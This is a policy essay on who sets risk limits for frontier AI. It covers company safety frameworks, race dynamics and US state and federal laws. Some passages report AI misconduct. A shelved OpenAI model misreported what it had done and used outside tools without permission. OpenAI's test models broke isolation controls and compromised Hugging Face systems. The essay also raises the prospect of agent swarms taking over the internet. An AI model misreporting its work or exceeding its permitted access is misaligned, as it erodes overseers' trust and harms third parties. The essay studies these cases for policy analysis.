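A company could reasonably argue that a young industry should not expect to match aviation. That is a fair defence of low scores on risk analysis, where the science is unsettled and even a combination of every company's best practices would reach only 39%. It is a much weaker defence on governance, where the same combination would reach 75% and steps such as naming a risk officer or stating who has a veto don't require a scientific breakthrough.

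The exact rankings deserve less weight. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite. They also ranked Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that assesses more than companies' frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

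### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been days or weeks from launching it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) described the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it.

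The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead without asking the user's permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI shelved it and turned to improving the safety of later models.

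This is good evidence that a limit a company sets for itself can bind. OpenAI gave up a more capable product shortly before launch, and the reports mention no regulator or court ordering it to. That counts against the view that companies write safety standards purely for show.

The cancellation is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a model that misreports its work and oversteps its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A model that customers like but that helps one of them build a weapon would be a much harder test of the company's restraint. The cancellation also affected only the planned update, not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

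Outsiders also could not have predicted the decision from the published framework, because its thresholds concern what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it behaved. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this kind of failure. It had acknowledged in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework, and on the day of the cancellation it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

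Jain's statement describes the kind of behaviour that fell short, but not how often it occurred or what rate would have passed. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because they did not have the model. If the threshold was simply the predecessor's performance, it could change with every release. One case also can't show how often these limits hold, especially since a cancelled launch makes the news, while a company that quietly lowers its threshold and releases on schedule does not.

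### The White House accord

The following day, 29 September, the White House agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but said it left questions unanswered.

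The accord contained four commitments, on internal safety teams, external auditors, technical controls and board oversight, but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published dates on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
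| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish.

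The published commitments leave most of the five decisions with the companies. They don't specify which harms count or how much risk is too much, and each company sets its own "minimum internal standards". Auditors could help determine whether a particular model is safe enough, but the company hires them, and without an agreed limit they can do little more than check whether the company followed its own rules. The commitments give nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. If something goes wrong, the accord provides for a board committee to review compliance, and any further consequences have to come from other law.

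Still, a public deadline lets outsiders see when a company misses it. The accord may also change more at companies such as Google DeepMind, whose framework includes little on governance, than at Anthropic, which already commissions an outside check of its procedures.

### Should companies set their own limits?

Developers see the evidence first. OpenAI's staff knew that Astra might be Critical before anyone outside could have tested the finished model. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough, so a detailed rule from outside could soon be wrong. This is a good reason to give companies a large role in estimating the risk, but it doesn't make them better judges of how much risk other people should bear. Companies can also share what they know, as Anthropic plans to do with its external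 reviewers.

Developers can also act faster than public bodies. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No legislature or court could respond in that time. But the acceptable level of risk does not need to change that quickly, and the same speed lets a company loosen its limit overnight.

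Against this stands the conflict of interest. Take some invented numbers. Releasing a model three months early earns its developer $1 billion and gives everyone else benefits worth another $1 billion. A catastrophe would cost society $5 trillion in all, but the developer is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that. Early release then pays for the developer as long as the added probability of catastrophe is below

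$$\frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{\$500\text{ billion}} = 0.2\%$$

but it pays for society only below

$$\frac{\$2\text{ billion}}{\$5{,}000\text{ billion}} = 0.04\%$$

A developer that followed its financial interest would accept five times as much risk as it should, even if it could estimate that risk perfectly, so better science would not fix the problem.

Executives care about more than money, and a catastrophe would harm them too. OpenAI, for example, has shelved a model. But a limit that depends on the character of the people in charge can change when they leave. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists partly to give weight to interests other than profit, but it does not approve ordinary release decisions.

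Letting developers revise their own rules is defensible, since nobody in 2023 knew enough to write a policy that would still make sense in 2026, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a record of the changes. But a company has the strongest reason to relax a limit when obeying it becomes expensive, which is also when the limit matters most. Majone worried that parliaments could not commit themselves over time, yet a parliament must at least change its policy in public and by majority vote, while a developer needs only the approval of its leadership or, at most, its board.

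A company's AI models can also harm other people before release. In the summer of 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke through controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards and had not been instructed to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its work and strengthened its controls. Hugging Face had no say in how strong the original controls should be, and a threshold for release would not have protected it.

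The remaining argument for letting developers set their own thresholds is that nobody else is ready to do it. Anthropic notes that external review of risk reports has no well-established organisations or procedures, and OpenAI wants to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". The argument is strong for now, because most models would have no limits if companies withdrew their own. But neither company treats it as a permanent answer. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate, and OpenAI is asking governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. How soon those institutions are ready depends partly on the companies, which have the models, the test results and many of the people who know how to interpret them.

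## How the least cautious competitor can set the level for everyone

Even a developer that keeps to strict limits controls only its own models. Suppose five companies can each build a model with the same dangerous capability, and releasing such a model would carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Four accept at most a 0.01% chance, so they don't release theirs. The fifth accepts up to 1% and releases its model. Everyone then faces a 0.5% risk, although the five companies' average tolerance is only about 0.2%.

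More generally, if company *i* accepts any risk up to $T_i$, somebody will release a capability with risk *r* whenever

$$r \le \max(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

In practice, the group's risk tolerance is therefore that of its least cautious company. It would stay the same even if the four cautious companies cut their own tolerance to zero, and a new competitor can raise it but can't lower it.

This assumes that one release is enough to do the damage, and that all five companies can build the capability at about the same time. The first assumption is realistic for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. The second is often false, and a cautious company that is ahead of the others then has more influence than the formula implies.

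### When everyone has the same tolerance

Even when companies tolerate the same amount of risk, the least cautious can set the level for all of them, because they estimate the risk differently. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Although all of the scientists may want what is best for the world, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, and the most optimistic of several estimates is usually too optimistic.

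Suppose a system really is too dangerous to release, and each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. One developer on its own makes the mistake 20% of the time. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

To get the group back to 20%, each developer would have to cut its own error rate to about 4.4%.

Real developers' estimates are correlated, since they use similar tests and training methods. If all five always reached the same verdict, the group would err 20% of the time, just like a single developer. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would err about 44% of the time. But correlation makes it more likely that all five are wrong at once, leaving no developer to warn of the danger. That happens about 0.03% of the time when they judge independently, compared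 with 20% when they always share a verdict. An outside evaluator working with every company would probably make the group err less often but make unanimous errors more likely.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position talk to each other, vote, or correct for the curse on their own. A developer can correct for it alone because its decision to release matters most when all the others have declined, and their refusal is evidence that the system is dangerous. If half of all systems are dangerous and each developer judges any system correctly 80% of the time, a developer that thinks a system safe has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it learns that the other four independently judged the same system dangerous, that chance rises to 98%. It should then hold the system back, even if it can't find a flaw in its own tests. In practice, rivals may not have released the system because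 they haven't built it yet, which is no evidence about its safety.

### How a race changes the tolerances

So far the tolerances have been fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model how competition changes them. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, on these assumptions:

- Each team has a level of skill, which chance places somewhere between 0 and μ.
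- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins.
- The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, in which case every team gets 0.
- Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

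If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, μ/(*ne*), capped at 1, which is full safety. If every team knows every team's skill, the leading team chooses Δ/*e*, with the same cap, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Its safety level therefore falls to zero as its lead shrinks to zero.

Take the case where *e* and μ are both 1. The most skilled team possible, taking every precaution, is then only as fast as the least skilled team taking none. Solving the model gives these chances of disaster:

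| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More teams usually mean more danger, mainly because the leader is less far ahead. But when each team knows only its own skill and enmity between teams is low, an extra team can reduce the risk, since the winner of a larger field tends to be more skilled and can take more precautions.

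The more surprising finding is that teams are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to give up nearly all its precautions to keep its lead. This complicates calls for developers to be more open, since publishing test results also tells rivals who is ahead. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, avoid much of the problem by asking developers to publish who can stop a release and how long checking takes compared with building, neither of which requires them to reveal what their models can do.

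The model is very abstract. It has one race and one winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI systems and can react to one another, so the percentages only illustrate the incentives. But losing seems to have become more expensive, which in the model means a higher *e*. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years, and a company that has made them needs the revenue from staying near the front.

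### What companies' rules say about rivals

Several developers' policies let them loosen their safeguards in response to less cautious competitors. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By 2025 the exception was much broader, covering any other developer that had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the extra risk from its models would be small. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

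OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

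The fourth condition is a real restraint, because two companies that each had to stay stricter than the other could not push each other's standards down. But a third company without such a clause could lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer and said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

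Competitors' models can also affect a threshold when a policy has no clause about rivals. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluator METR, Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model arguably doesn't uniquely enable it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's corresponding threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Competitors can't change either baseline, although both companies can still reconsider the safeguards that a threshold triggers.

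The argument that a model adds little to existing risk is often correct for one release, but risk can accumulate when each developer makes the same argument in turn. Suppose two companies each refuse to add more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk their rival has created. After ten alternating releases, the total could have risen by a full percentage point without either company breaking its rule.

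In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve companies had policies with conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic was in both groups. Two months later it rewrote its policy and dropped the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

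This describes competition well, but the old policy already had an exception for reckless rivals, which Anthropic could have used if one appeared. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic's conduct normally depends on everyone else's. The change also gives other companies less reason to hold back, since each of them can now point to Anthropic. A newer rule provides a partial safeguard. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on rivals' risks, so someone other than the chief executive has to look at the argument.

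### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that he thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could have been catastrophic if the models had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of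 AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not require it to slow down. Amodei described the second as requiring coordination across the industry. He also wanted a narrow waiver from US antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

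OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he said that progress should be slower than it could be and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That comes closer to accepting a disadvantage regardless of what rivals do, but Altman did not specify a speed or a limit. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", which committed xAI to nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Because the developer most tolerant of risk can set the level for everyone, his refusal could matter more than the others' agreement, provided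 Meta can keep up with them.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* as saying that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He argued that the two companies *were* the frontier. He rejected both an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them form a cartel, and an approval process that would replace product liability.

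Sacks is right that the law does not stop a company from slowing itself down. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, a purely voluntary pause raises little antitrust concern because the main US prohibition requires an agreement between companies. But Sacks was telling two competitors to agree, and an agreement not to build a product could bring them legal trouble. If he meant that each should stop separately, the company that stops first loses business to the other, and if both stop, they lose it to Meta.

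Lawfare also describes a more developed scheme, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and the other developers are told. They then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and brought it under control. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, since one alarming result is enough to stop everybody. It would also make needless pauses more common. If five developers tested similar safe models, and each test had an independent 20% chance of wrongly failing one, there would be a 67% chance of a needless industry-wide pause. That may be acceptable for the worst dangers, but companies would want very good tests before agreeing to the scheme. The antitrust risk depends on how firmly they commit to it.

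The White House accord later that month set no common limit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation including limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. His request invites suspicion because a slowdown that applies equally to all companies tends to keep the leader ahead. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to choose the speed.

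### How much one cautious developer can achieve

A company that pauses alone can delay the release of a dangerous capability by up to the length of its lead. Suppose the leader could release the capability today and its nearest rival needs four more months. If the leader waits six months, defenders get four months to fix vulnerable software before the rival can release it. After that, the rival's tolerance for risk determines whether the capability is released. The leading team in the race model can similarly use its lead to work on safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone may sacrifice years of progress and fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer, but this is too pessimistic when the company is ahead.

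The delay could last longer if rivals learn from the leader. *America First*, an essay on coordination among US developers, speculates that foreign models depend partly on the public capabilities of American ones. If so, holding back American releases would slow everyone. The essay acknowledges that there is little evidence for this and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from US models. But holding back a release does nothing about dangers inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from models that were being tested.

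Amodei adds that a leading company can raise its competitors' standards. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible for practices that are much less of a burden than losing good researchers. It is weaker evidence that competitors would copy a delay of several months, and Amodei's company benefits from the story. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

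Customers can punish carelessness, but mostly the kind they notice, such as a model that lies about its work. Insurers have a better motive, because they would pay for harm to third parties and could charge a reckless developer more. But an insurer needs a record of losses to set a premium, and no ordinary policy would cover a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. Sacks relies on product liability and market pressure, and the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so liability is weakest against the largest catastrophes.

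A binding rule would lower the highest risk tolerance among the companies it covers, but the least cautious developer outside it could still set the level for everyone. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the US House committee responsible for AI legislation, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to copy American limits, as White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while America has roughly ten times as much computing power as China. If that is right, Guthrie's objection is weak against rules on testing and safeguards but stronger against a deliberate slowdown, which would use up some of the lead. According to the same essay, most advocates of a full pause accept this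 and want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, wants a treaty that China also signs.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate, wherever their developers are based. Users can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them, and can often remove the safeguards. A government can stop a company under its jurisdiction from publishing a model's weights, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

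## What legislatures have written into law

A legislature can bind every developer in its territory to the same limit, including the least cautious one. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since September 2025. Each legislature defined which harms count as catastrophic, but let developers decide how likely such a harm may be before they must withhold a model. California's and New York's legislatures had earlier passed bills that would have given courts the final decision on that likelihood, but neither governor accepted that rule.

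### Three laws on one template

California wrote the template. SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must:

- publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
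- follow that framework;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

This made a company's voluntary promises enforceable. If a developer breaks its own framework, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

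The law penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also relax its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state has no power to reject the change or stop a release. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the risks, but it did not make such care a legal duty.

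It is also unclear how the state would learn of a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does and also lets developers set the thresholds. Its disclosure rules are stricter than SB 53's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and they must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

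A New York act bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a state office. The act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts as the contents of the statement, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois kept most of this and added a yearly independent audit, which no other state had required, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both the framework requirement and the audits start on 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The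 auditor may see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The audits should fix much of the enforcement problem. They don't change how much risk a developer may accept, because the auditor compares the developer's conduct with the law and the developer's own framework. A developer whose framework tolerated a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could pass if it had published the framework and followed it.

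### What "50 deaths or $1 billion" settles

The figures in all three laws describe how bad a single incident has to be, not how likely it may be. The laws cover only risks that are "foreseeable and material".

Suppose one model has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of helping someone kill 60 people, and another has a one-in-fifty chance. Sixty deaths exceed the law's figure in both cases. A lawyer could argue that the smaller risk isn't "material", but that word only determines whether the developer has to manage the risk. The developer of the more dangerous model must assess the risk, apply its own safeguards and publish a summary. It may then release the model if its own framework allows. To set a risk tolerance, the legislature would have needed to specify a maximum probability, such as one in a million per year, or at least say when the chance is too high.

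The definition of harm is narrow. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that people direct closely with a model's help therefore appears to fall outside the definition, even if it kills many people. So does harm that builds up slowly. If a model helped criminals steal $5 million from each of 1,000 companies, the losses would total $5 billion, but probably no single incident would come near the threshold.

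The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. If an attack like the one OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face during testing injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion, all three laws would require the developer to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the test must not have been designed to provoke it. New York's original bill would have covered such an attack more easily, because it included any case of a model acting on its own, without a user's request, that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

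### The rule against "unreasonable risk"

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have covered a company's internal use of a model, except for training and evaluation.

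The original RAISE bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a similar ban and set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Under either bill, the decision about a model would have gone roughly like this:

1. The developer tests the model, adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is reasonable.
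2. If the state's Attorney General disagrees, the Attorney General sues, without having to wait for a catastrophe.
3. A court decides whether the risk is unreasonable, and can order the developer to keep the model off the market.

Under SB 1047, courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. A state agency would have published yearly advice on preventing unreasonable risks, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have been required to consider the advice, but not to follow it.

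The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which gives engineers little guidance. A court would surely have rejected a one-in-ten chance of mass casualties and accepted one in a billion. Between those extremes, nobody could have known the limit until judges had decided some cases. With only a handful of frontier developers, those decisions might have taken many years. Comparing a developer with similar developers could also have weakened the limit, since a careless company looks better when its competitors are careless too.

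But even with this vague wording, some level of risk would have been too high whatever the company's framework allowed, and somebody outside the company could have enforced that limit. According to the summary, developers can already be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The bills would have let a court apply a similar standard before anyone was hurt.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. That is a reasonable concern about a fixed list of tests or a fixed computing-power threshold, but a weaker objection to the bill's ban on unreasonable risk, because a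 court could have considered whatever was known at the time.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In the negotiations, legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, the more detailed frameworks and the new office, but lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

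Hochul had a point, since a company that may face a court order should be able to tell what is illegal. But a number or a list of conditions for release would have made the rule more specific. The final act specifies deadlines and documents but sets no limit on the risk.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* also criticized the bill, arguing that it let the Attorney General determine what counts as an unreasonable risk and made it hard for legislators and their constituents to have a say. This is partly right, because the Attorney General would have chosen which cases to bring, and the threat of a lawsuit might have been enough to delay a release. But a judge would have made the final decision, and the legislature could have amended the standard if it disliked the results. The act that replaced the bill leaves the decision to companies,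 which are less accountable to voters than an elected Attorney General.

| Decision | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | SB 1047 and original RAISE bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | The legislature | The legislature |
| How much risk is too much | The developer | The legislature in words ("unreasonable"), then a court |
| Whether a model is below that level | The developer; Illinois adds an auditor who checks compliance | The developer first, then a court if the Attorney General sues |
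| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | A court |
| Who answers afterwards | The developer, through fines for breaking the reporting rules or its own framework | The developer, through larger fines and, in California, damages |

### Proposals in Congress

Several federal bills would take some of these decisions away from developers. The most far-reaching came out of talks between Senators John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The federal government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

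Under California's SB 1047, a model could go on sale unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to stop it, whereas the Senate plan would let the government stop it and leave the company to go to court. This difference matters a great deal when the evidence is uncertain, because the side that doesn't have to prove its case tends to win. The senators had not agreed how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text. The bill would also override state AI laws.

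By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

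*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes other bipartisan bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Government staff would then help judge how dangerous a model is. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" that a person can activate, but this doesn't settle how dangerous a system has to be before someone stops it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are promoting a comprehensive bill, the FRONTIER Act.

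Some campaigners want Congress to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to pause the use of AI to improve AI. The legislature would then decide that the risk is too high, and no agency or company would have to estimate a probability. But someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a pause on self-improvement would cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software. If it does, ordinary work at every developer becomes illegal. If it doesn't, the official who decides which improvements are forbidden has much of the power that the ban was supposed to keep in Congress. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation in general, but supporters of the ban would face the same problem.

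None of these bills had become law when the House began a recess that lasted until after the 3 November election. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. A week after the election, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still treated federal policy as unsettled. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

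### How well legislatures can set the limit

Legislators have the clearest mandate of anyone who might set a risk tolerance, and their support for AI safety laws has been broad. SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. But the bill requires frameworks, reports and audits rather than setting a maximum risk. Nobody knows whether the same majorities would have agreed on one, and New York's experience suggests that a maximum is the provision most likely to be dropped in negotiations.

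A statute is also harder to change than a company's policy, but so far the statutes lock in only the duties to publish and report, and each company can still change the limit in its framework. Federal law can also override state laws, including SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

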